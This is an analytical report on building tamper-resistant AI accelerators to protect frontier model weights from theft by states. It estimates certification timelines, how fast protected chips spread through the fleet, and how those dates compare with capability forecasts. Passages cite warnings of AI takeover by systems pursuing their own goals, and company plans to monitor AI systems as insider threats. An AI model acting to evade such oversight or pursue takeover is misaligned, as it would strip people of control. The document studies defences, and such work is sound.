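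The alternative is to rely partly on argument. The maker might show that the weights are always encrypted outside the processor, that the key exists in only one circuit, that the sensors detect any opening above a certain size, and that erasure finishes before a probe can reach the key. Mathematical proof can establish some of the logic, but the claims about sensors and probes depend on how well the maker knows attackers' tools. Such an argument fits RAND's cautious wording for SL5, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it succeeds.

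### The schedule with testing after and alongside

We assume that testing takes 12 months in a laboratory and then six at NIST, with a government team attacking samples during the same 12 months as the laboratory work. If testing starts when production does, the certificate arrives 18 months later.

In the faster plan, the laboratory reviews the design and tests the sensors and erasure circuits on prototypes during development. This is assumed to leave only six months of testing for the final hardware. A new chip's first silicon comes back about five months after tape-out, so the laboratory finishes in month 11 and NIST in month 17. Production starts in month 12, five months before the certificate arrives. The enclosure's design is finished in July 2028, six months before production, and its certificate arrives in July 2029.

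| | Sealed enclosure | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Production starts | January 2029 | January 2031 to January 2032 |
| Certificate, testing after the design | July 2030 | July 2032 to July 2033 |
| Certificate, testing alongside the design | July 2029 | June 2031 to June 2032 |
| Time saved | 12 months | 13 months |

In the faster plan, the government team starts testing the first final samples while NIST is still working and finishes at the same time as NIST, so it causes no delay unless it finds a problem. Waiting for the certificate before starting would add a year to either plan. If NIST's old queue returned, a wait like the Amazon chip's 301 days would delay every certificate in both plans by about ten months.

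Early testing also makes a failed test less damaging. Gekker and colleagues give two weeks as an example deadline for fixing urgent flaws. That is realistic for firmware but not for a tamper circuit, because revising the silicon takes six to nine months. If testers find the flaw in the first samples, the maker can correct it before filling racks with faulty chips. However, the maker may later change the chip for other reasons, and the laboratory would then have to repeat the affected tests. In the worst case, this uses up six of the 13 months saved.

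### Waiting for a standard or buying without one

US federal agencies have to buy validated cryptography, so they must wait for a device to be certified. A private AI company can use the device the day it arrives or choose to wait for the certificate.

There are good reasons to wait for a standard. Chip makers are more likely to invest in tamper response if all their customers want the same thing, and separate contracts could give them several incompatible targets. A mistake in a provisional specification would also be slow to fix, because a software update can't add a missing sensor and the next design takes about three years.

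A certificate shows only that one version passed on one date. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update after the first validation for 324 of them. A commenter blamed the rules, since a vendor that changes the code may have to pay for a new validation and wait a year or more. This discourages updates, which is dangerous for a device facing attackers who keep finding new flaws. Certificates can also expire for reasons unrelated to the product's security. All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*), including the one for IBM's 4770 card. Two months later, IBM's applications for the same card under FIPS 140-3 were still in review.

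A rough calculation favours ordering chips to a provisional specification over waiting for a standard. Suppose that waiting takes two years, and that a bad provisional specification adds three years for a new design. If *p* is the chance that the provisional specification is bad, ordering now adds an expected 3*p* years of delay, so it is quicker unless *p* is above two thirds. Waiting doesn't guarantee a good standard either. The calculation leaves out money, but a chip with inadequate tamper protection would still work as an ordinary accelerator.

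A laboratory can reduce the risk by using its contract to specify the parts that nobody can change later, such as the sensors, the erasure circuits and the control over memory isolation. The contract could leave reporting formats and most of the firmware open until a standard appears. It could also make payment depend on an independent team attacking the first silicon. That would give the maker a reason to involve testers from the start, and the laboratory would have the test results before the chips arrived in volume.

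## Estimating how fast protected chips fill the fleet

If every maker built the protection into its new accelerators, protected chips could supply half of the world's AI computing power about a year and a half after they first shipped. That assumes the industry is still growing as fast as it did in 2026. If spending on chips has levelled off by then, reaching half would take more than two and a half years. A laboratory could protect a single model much sooner, because training or running one needs only a small fraction of the chips sold in a year.

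### Growth does most of the replacing

Suppose the installed fleet has computing power *C* on the day the first protected chip ships, and its total multiplies by *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *C* × *g*^*t*. If every chip added since that day is protected and nobody retires an old one, the unprotected part is still *C*, so

protected share = 1 − *C* ÷ (*C* × *g*^*t*) = 1 − *g*^(−*t*).

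With *g* = 2.5, the share is 60% after one year and 84% after two.

Protected chips spread slowly through a fleet of constant size. If chips serve for six years and owners replace a sixth of them each year with protected ones, the protected share is only 17% after one year and 33% after two. People who worry about replacement cycles usually assume this kind of fleet. But a fleet of 100 units that grows 2.5-fold each year gains 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second. After two years, the original 100 make up only 16% of the total, even if they all keep running.

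If only half of the new capacity has the protection, the results halve to 30% and 42%, and the protected share never passes 50%.

Retirement is easy to add. If growth is steady and each chip serves for *L* years, then for any *t* up to *L*

protected share = (1 − *g*^(−*t*)) ÷ (1 − *g*^(−*L*)).

As *g* approaches 1, this becomes *t* ÷ *L*, the result for a constant fleet.

| Yearly growth | Six-year life: after 1 year | after 2 years | Three-year life: after 1 year | after 2 years |
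|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 60% | 84% | 64% | 90% |
| 2× | 51% | 76% | 57% | 86% |
| 1.5× | 37% | 61% | 47% | 79% |
| 1.3× | 29% | 51% | 42% | 75% |
| None | 17% | 33% | 33% | 67% |

### Which growth rate and service life to use

The best data on growth come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which measures computing power in H100 equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. By this measure, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch estimate of 3.3-fold a year also covers 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT, so 2.5 is the better figure for today.

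It may be too high for 2029 or 2031, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and found that the largest buyers were increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Five more years at that pace would bring annual spending to about $14 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of today's world economy. If spending stayed flat, capacity shipped would still grow about 1.3-fold a year, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The 1.3 row is therefore a reasonable pessimistic case for a new chip that arrives in 2031.

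A sudden halt in growth would slow the spread of protected chips less than that row suggests, because the fleet would still be young. If shipments froze at the level of the last year of 2.5-fold growth, that year's shipments would be 60% of the fleet at the time of the freeze. Protected chips would then make up 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 38% of capacity after one year and 55% after two.

Estimates of service life vary more. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their GPUs over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Meta raised its estimate for most servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, according to a filing quoted by Hudson Labs. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) notes that Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five that same month, citing the pace of technology. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, while Nvidia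 defends four to six (National Law Review). Epoch AI assumes three to six years.

This argument matters a lot to shareholders, but it has very little effect on this estimate as long as the fleet grows fast. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting the service life from six years to three raises the first-year share only from 60% to 64%, whereas the same cut would double the share in a fleet of constant size.

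### A check against Blackwell

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in the last quarter of 2024, provides a test of the formula. Epoch AI's shipment estimates imply that by the end of September 2025, Blackwell made up 54% of the computing power Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022 (5.7 million of 10.7 million H100 equivalents). Nvidia's cumulative total had roughly tripled over the preceding year, so the formula would have predicted 68%.

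The formula's estimate was too high because Nvidia kept selling older chips while it increased Blackwell production. Blackwell provided 41% of Nvidia's new capacity in its first quarter, 77% in the next and 95% by the third quarter of 2025. The slow start was equivalent to a delay of about four months.

Chips also take time to get from the factory into service. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, which corresponds to a lag of one or two quarters. Together, the slow start and the installation lag add about seven to ten months to the formula's result.

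At 2.5-fold growth the formula reaches 50% after nine months, so half the fleet would be protected 16 to 19 months after the new chip enters production. At 1.3-fold growth, with chips lasting six years, it would take 30 to 33 months. If production starts between January 2031 and January 2032, the chip would provide half of the world's capacity between May 2032 and August 2033 if growth stays fast, or between July 2033 and October 2034 if spending is flat.

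Those dates assume all makers start together, which is unlikely. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, and Google about 22%. If market shares held and only one company adopted the protection, the formula's 60% and 84% would fall to 39% and 55% for Nvidia, or 13% and 18% for Google. Google's share may be rising, however. Its supplier Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

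Published estimates of turnover are longer, mostly because they use a stricter end point. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier work. At 2.5-fold growth, the formula gives a protected share of 92% after 2.7 years and 97% after 3.9, so their end point is a fleet in which old chips make up almost none of the total.

### The laboratories' own fleets

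Leading laboratories have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, 75% of its fleet would be protected after one year and 94% after two. Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

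OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow everyone else forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they would be using about 80% of it, and their growth would have to slow to the world's rate. If the five years start at the end of 2025, this slowdown would come just before the new chip enters production. A fourfold growth rate is therefore more plausible for an enclosure that ships in 2029 than for a new chip in 2031.

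Measuring capacity in H100 equivalents probably understates how much of the work of serving users moves to new chips, because newer chips do more useful work per calculation. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If *g* is 4.6, protected chips could handle 78% of that work after one year, before allowing for the slow start and installation.

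### How many chips one model needs

Most of the world's accelerators never hold the weights of a frontier model. The five leading developers probably had less than half of the accelerators in operation at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller models, systems for recommending videos and advertisements, or other workloads that a foreign state is unlikely to spend a billion dollars to steal.

Even a laboratory at SL5 would need protected chips for only some of its work. Thiergart and colleagues put only the systems with direct access to protected weights inside "weight enclaves", the most isolated part of the network. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals happen there. Experiments that AI models carry out on other, less sensitive models can run elsewhere on the network.

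OpenAI is the best example because it has published the most about its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025 about half of its computing power went to research and training and half to serving users, or roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents each.

**Training** the final model takes a minority of the research half if the pattern Epoch found for 2024 still holds, which suggests fewer than 435,000 H100 equivalents. The largest data centre sets a similar ceiling, because the draft standard confines each enclave to one facility. The largest at the end of 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents.

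**Internal use** is the hardest to estimate, since no laboratory publishes a figure. The number of chips needed depends on how many researchers and AI agents use the model at once. Storage isn't the limit, because eight chips with 432 gigabytes of memory each, as on AMD's MI455X, hold about 3.5 terabytes, so one copy of a model might fit on a few dozen chips at most. If internal use takes 10% to 25% of the research half, it needs about 90,000 to 220,000 H100 equivalents. This range is a guess, and it would be too low for a laboratory that had automated most of its research.

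**Public service** by OpenAI itself took about 870,000. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks may add around 25% to OpenAI's total, or about 440,000. The sum of about 1.3 million covers all of OpenAI's models, so it is an upper estimate for any one of them.

Adding Epoch's estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 to Voronoi's figure for the fourth gives shipments of about 14 million H100 equivalents for the year. The table compares each use with that total and converts each use into Nvidia B200 chips, at about 2.5 H100s per B200, and into racks of 72 B200s.

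| Use of one frontier model | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 2025 shipments | B200 chips | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 470,000 | Up to 3% | Up to 190,000 | Up to 2,600 |
| Internal use | 90,000 to 220,000 | 0.6% to 1.5% | 35,000 to 90,000 | 500 to 1,200 |
| Public service | 870,000 to 1.3 million | 6% to 9% | 340,000 to 520,000 | 4,800 to 7,200 |

So a protected product with 5% of the market could cover one laboratory's training and internal use within a year, but probably not its public service. Moving everything the five leading developers run, about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, onto protected chips would take 43% of a year's shipments.

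Computing needs and chip shipments will both be far larger by 2029. Training may keep roughly the same share of shipments. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, which would be about 4% of 2027 shipments if shipments grow 2.5-fold a year. Serving the public could take a larger share, because the laboratories are growing faster than the market. If OpenAI's annual growth factor stayed a third higher than the market's for three years, the 6% to 9% share would become 15% to 22%.

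Based on these numbers, the sealed enclosure looks like the better choice for internal use. A manufacturer could plausibly build several hundred sealed racks in its first year, but several thousand would be a major industrial project. The numbers also show that a laboratory has to convert only a small part of its fleet to reach the fourth milestone, when every readable copy of one model is on protected chips.

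### What holds deployment back after shipment

The first obstacle is clusters that mix protected and unprotected chips. A large training run spreads the model's weights over many thousands of chips, and the unprotected chips would expose the weights. A laboratory therefore needs enough protected chips for a whole cluster before it can train on them safely. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100 equivalents in 2025. At that rate, acquiring 470,000 of them would have taken around four months, if all its suppliers had delivered the same protected product.

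Any loss of performance makes customers reluctant to switch the protection on. If full protection slowed chips by 10%, a laboratory whose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about six weeks, while one that grows 1.3-fold would need almost five months. The wasted money is harder to ignore than the delay, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a 10% loss would waste about $1 billion a quarter.

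A security feature can go unused long after the hardware arrives because its software isn't ready. Confidential computing reached Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks almost two years after the first Blackwell shipments. Such a delay postpones protection, but suitable chips are still being installed in the meantime, and the finished software can then protect all of them. The laboratory also has to adapt, because allowing only signed code to run would be a big change for researchers who rewrite their programs several times a day.

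Buildings may take longer to prepare than software. The draft standard bases its facility requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. It calls for radio shielding, controlled entrances, and shielded enclosures for racks that process protected models. It also strictly limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these transfer limits may make training one model across several sites infeasible, and that laboratories can't add such security features to existing facilities at short notice.

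Construction has to begin early, even for ordinary data centres. Epoch AI's records first list Hyperion in December 2024, with nothing running, three years before it is due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents. Smaller sites are quicker. Google's Goodnight site had no capacity in May 2025 and was due to reach 250,000 H100 equivalents by August 2026, enough for the whole range assumed for internal use. Neither schedule includes the shielding, so a laboratory that wants to install sealed racks in January 2029 should probably be designing the building in 2027, before the racks are finished.

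Finally, laboratories will keep old chips as long as computing power is scarce. Rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30% in early 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI also rents most of its chips under long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. Keeping old chips hardly changes the protected share of a fast-growing fleet, but a laboratory short of capacity will be tempted to run its best model on every chip it has, including the old ones. It could instead use the old chips for smaller models and experiments, but then it could serve fewer users with its best model.

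The laboratories can't decide all of this themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If those five bought only protected chips, most new capacity would be protected. If they decided that protection cost too much, a laboratory would have to pay extra for a separate protected cluster.

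## Comparing the hardware date with forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A secure accelerator comes too late if a foreign state already has the model. The rough probabilities below give the hardware about an even chance of being in service before the kind of model that a state would most want to steal. Most of the uncertainty is about AI rather than chips. AI forecasts published in 2026 differ by some 20 years, partly because they are for different events. If the dangerous model arrives in 2028, no hardware programme that starts in January 2027 can protect it.

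### Which abilities would put a model on a state's shortlist

A laboratory needs SL5 only for models near the top of some government's list of targets. A model could rank that high if it can do AI research, hack, or help make biological or chemical weapons.

AI research is the draft SL5 standard's main use case. Thiergart and colleagues expect a laboratory close to automating its research to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A state that stole an automated researcher could likewise use many copies to develop the next model, if it had enough chips to run them, whereas a stolen chatbot would be a good product but soon go out of date. A rival might also want to sabotage the research, so Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect models against tampering and shutdown as well as theft.

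A model that is good at hacking would be useful to an intelligence agency immediately, since the agency already has targets and people who know how to exploit newly found flaws. The agency could rent such a model through a front company, but the developer's filters would block many of its requests, and the developer could see from its logs what the agency was after. Stealing the weights would let the agency avoid both the filters and the logging.

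The case for SL5 is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, because models help people without expertise the most, and the strongest states have plenty of expertise. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy reflected this by requiring protection against theft by non-state attackers for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. But some states have weaker weapons programmes, and in March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic (2026)). A strong state could also steal a model for some other purpose and then let it leak.

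The draft standard applies to "covered models", but each laboratory decides which abilities make a model covered. Two laboratories with equally capable models could therefore disagree about whether those models need SL5.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is to match safeguards to a model's abilities when the attacker is a state. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state.

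Anthropic then completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, separating what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial version of the company's explanation, cites as one reason RAND's 2024 judgement that protection against states would need help from the national security community. The same page says that published goals replace hard commitments. These goals include "moonshot" research projects on information security, which Anthropic had launched by April.

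*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Doubling each researcher's productivity isn't enough, because research also depends on things like computing power.

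On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

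At this point the policy calls for Anthropic to record its critical development work and use AI to watch the records for threats from employees and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and externally reviewed reports. Zinner lists no requirement for accelerators that can resist state attackers. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

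The change log is less informative about the other two abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. The log includes no separate threshold for hacking.

Anthropic declared its own research threshold met about three months after it had said its safeguards did not cover state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. If a doubled pace of progress is the dangerous capability, it has already arrived, before the hardware. The rest of this section uses a more demanding milestone, a model that can do nearly all of a laboratory's AI research by itself.

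### Dates for different events

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved forecasts more than any other evidence in late 2026. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing from METR's findings that the company had crossed it by November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

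Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a company as having a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the group's forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

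They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent pace of improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI boosts their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods start from METR's uncertain figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The full model had also just forecast badly, since three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's work. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

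The group's forecasts have changed quickly all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and by November he expected one in 2027. A chip maker that commits to a three-year design can't follow forecasts that shift by a year from one quarter to the next, so it has to plan for a wide range of dates.

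Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). According to Wells (*Driverless*, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and no human could stop them. In an interview published a few days later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without slowing. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

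The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050.

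| Who | When | Event | Date or probability | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cited by Thiergart and colleagues | By March 2026 | Automated AI researchers | By 2028 | Company target |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited by Thiergart and colleagues | By March 2026 | AI builds its own successor | Perhaps only one to two years away | Loose estimate |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Forecast, assuming no big slowdown |
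| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Forecast, assuming no big slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Forecast, assuming no slowing |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | Warning |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Medians of 2047 and 2050 | Forecast, assuming it happens this century |

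These dates are for different milestones, so averaging them would be a mistake. An automated AI researcher has to master one occupation, in which much of the work happens on computers and experiments give quick feedback. The institute's milestone requires AI to master every desk job, so it won't be reached until AI masters the one that is hardest to automate. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2028 and the broader milestone in 2047 without contradiction.

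A takeover requires powerful AI, goals that conflict with ours, and a failure to stop it, so it should be less likely than the ability alone. The statements also have different conditions. OpenAI's target is a goal the company could miss. The institute's respondents answered in April and May, before METR published.

Two of the forecasts do conflict. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to the institute's milestone, yet one forecast gives an even chance of arrival before 2028 and the other gives a median date of 2047. New evidence since May explains some of the gap, but probably not 20 years of it. The two groups seem to disagree about how quickly faster AI research would lead to progress in everything else. That disagreement matters less for stolen weights, because a state would want AI that can automate research long before AI could do every other job.

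### A worked comparison

This calculation uses round numbers, which nobody has published as forecasts, to show which assumptions matter.

Suppose the hardware first protects a frontier model in early 2029 (25% likely), early 2031 (50%) or early 2034 (25%). These are roughly the dates for a sealed enclosure finished on schedule, a new chip finished on schedule, and a new chip that is delayed. Suppose also that the dangerous capability arrives in 2028 (40%), mid-2032 (30%) or 2045 (30%). The first date matches OpenAI's target, the last is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, and mid-2032 represents everything in between.

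| Capability arrives | Likelihood | Hardware in early 2029 (25%) | Hardware in early 2031 (50%) | Hardware in early 2034 (25%) | Chance that hardware is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | Late | Late | Late | 0% |
| Mid-2032 | 30% | In time | In time | Late | 75% |
| 2045 | 30% | In time | In time | In time | 100% |

If the two dates are independent, the chance that hardware comes first is

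0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 52.5%.

If the programme starts two years later, the hardware dates become early 2031, early 2033 and early 2036. Only the earliest now beats mid-2032, and the result falls to

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 37.5%.

A two-year delay therefore lowers the chance that the hardware arrives in time by 15 percentage points. A one-year delay appears to have no effect, because hardware due in early 2031 would slip to early 2032 and still arrive a few months before mid-2032. This is an artefact of using three dates instead of a smooth distribution. In reality, each year of delay would lower the chance, perhaps by seven or eight points.

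The result depends most on how likely the capability is to arrive in 2028. The next table varies that probability and splits the remaining probability equally between mid-2032 and 2045.

| Chance that the capability arrives in 2028 | Hardware first, starting in January 2027 | Hardware first, starting two years later | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 15 points |
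| 60% | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| 80% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5 points |

The AI Futures Project's forecast falls near the bottom of the table, and the forecasts of the institute's panel, even for AI research, fall near the top or above it. People who expect the capability soonest are usually the most alarmed, but the last column shows that they have the least to gain from starting a hardware programme promptly, because it would probably finish too late. The programme is most valuable to someone who expects the capability in the early 2030s.

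No known hardware programme would be ready in time in the 2028 case. More money would not change this, because even a new chip that took no time to design would not arrive before January 2029. A maker that had already been working in secret for a couple of years might be in time, but nobody has reported one. Hardware that arrived in 2029 or 2031 could still protect later models, but by then a thief with an automated researcher could be building later models too.

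The three hardware probabilities add up to 100%, so the calculation optimistically assumes that somebody will build the device by early 2034. If there is a 20% chance that nobody builds it before 2045, the result falls from 52.5% to 42%.

### How the two dates affect each other

The calculation also treats the hardware date and the capability date as independent, which they aren't. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists ways that rapid AI progress could speed up or delay the hardware. It could help engineers develop the hardware and push governments to act sooner, but it could also bring international turmoil and large disasters.

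AI that is nearly good enough to automate AI research should also be good at designing and verifying circuits, so the hardware would come earlier in worlds where the capability comes early. Suppose the two dates in the example are linked as tightly as possible, so that early hardware always goes with an early capability and late hardware with a late one. The hardware due in 2034 would then fall entirely in worlds where the capability arrives in 2045, so even the late hardware would come first. This would raise the chance that hardware comes first from 52.5% to 60%.

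The figure cannot exceed 60% if the hardware is not available by 2028, and it cannot fall below 30% if the hardware arrives before 2045. AI tools, money or bad luck could affect only the mid-2032 case.

Alarm about AI progress could quickly increase funding for secure hardware. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training a model, partly to improve the security of its weights, suggests that evidence of faster progress can change a company's priorities. If a frightening demonstration came in 2028, governments might pay for secure hardware on a scale that no customer would consider today. That would leave about four years before a capability forecast for mid-2032, enough to develop a sealed enclosure and perhaps just enough to develop a new chip. But if the demonstration is the dangerous capability itself, the funding would start only once that capability already existed.

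Attackers would have better AI too. A chip design finalized in 2029 has to withstand whatever attacks AI systems find in 2032, and the chip's circuits can't be updated. A chip maker that builds a signature method into its root of trust also has to guess which methods will stay secure for the chip's whole working life. If the guess is wrong, an attacker could forge attestations without opening any device. Current methods may not stay secure that long. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that in December 2026 US security agencies and eight large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

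War or sanctions could delay the hardware when it is most needed. Leading accelerators depend on factories in Taiwan, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says rapid AI progress is particularly likely to raise tensions between the United States and China. In the example, if war or sanctions cut the hardware's chance of being ready before mid-2032 from 75% to 25%, the overall result would drop to 37.5%, the same as when the programme starts two years late.

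Laboratories could also deliberately delay dangerous capabilities until secure hardware is available. Christiano wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If they all did, the hardware would come before the capabilities, but nothing currently obliges them to do this.

### Whether SL5 would hold against a determined state

Secure accelerators that arrive before dangerous capabilities are no use if their protection fails. RAND's experts disagreed about whether any system could stop an OC5 operation, and people who work in security still disagree about it.

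"Plausibly thwart" could mean an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority operation fails to get the weights within two years. Supporters of SL5 don't claim that it is unbreakable, and a laboratory would still find this level of protection very useful. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a thief who needs three years may get something of little value. Strong defences also force the attacker into slower and riskier methods, such as recruiting several insiders, which give the laboratory more chances to notice. A state can run only a few of these operations, so each one that fails also means it gave up another target.

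Sceptics answer that a file used every day by many machines and people cannot be protected for even two years. They think RAND's list of attacks omits standard espionage techniques and that its countermeasures would fail against a determined state. They also doubt that any laboratory would adopt the measures in full, because complete isolation from outside networks and strict control of suppliers would disrupt nearly everything it does. Organisations facing such disruption tend to adopt a weaker substitute and describe it as equivalent. Some sceptics conclude that the effort should go into limiting the damage after a theft.

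Part of the dispute is about what "a state's full effort" means. The $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would have strong reason to spend more. The sceptics are probably right about that kind of effort, and even some supporters of SL5 expect laboratories to need something stronger soon after reaching it. An 80% chance that SL5 would hold for two years against an OC5 operation, as RAND defined it, is at least believable if the laboratory does everything SL5 requires. The sceptics' doubt about adoption is harder to answer, because the laboratories haven't yet shown that they will accept the cost.

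The disagreement has a large effect on the worked example, in which the hardware has a 52.5% chance of arriving before the dangerous capabilities. If the whole system then has an 85% chance of staying secure for two years, the chance of both is about 45%. If it has only a 20% chance of staying secure, the chance of both is about 10%. If the risk stays constant, an 80% to 90% chance of staying secure for two years falls to 51% to 73% over six years.

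A state could also bypass the accelerators by stealing the recipe for training the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe, and "maybe even" the weights. Tamper response on a chip does not protect the recipe, which is in research code, documents and people's heads. Harjas (2026) notes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A thief with only the recipe would still need the money and enough advanced chips to train the model.

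### What slowing AI development would do

Slowing AI development also changes the comparison, because it delays the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. In the example, "2028" is assumed to mean mid-2028, and hardware work is assumed to continue at its normal pace.

| Delay to the capability | Chance that hardware is first |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| One year | 62.5% |
| Two years | 70% |
| Three years | 90% |

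A three-year delay helps so much because it moves the 2028 case to mid-2031, after the new chip's most likely date. In the example, only slowing down can raise the result above 60%.

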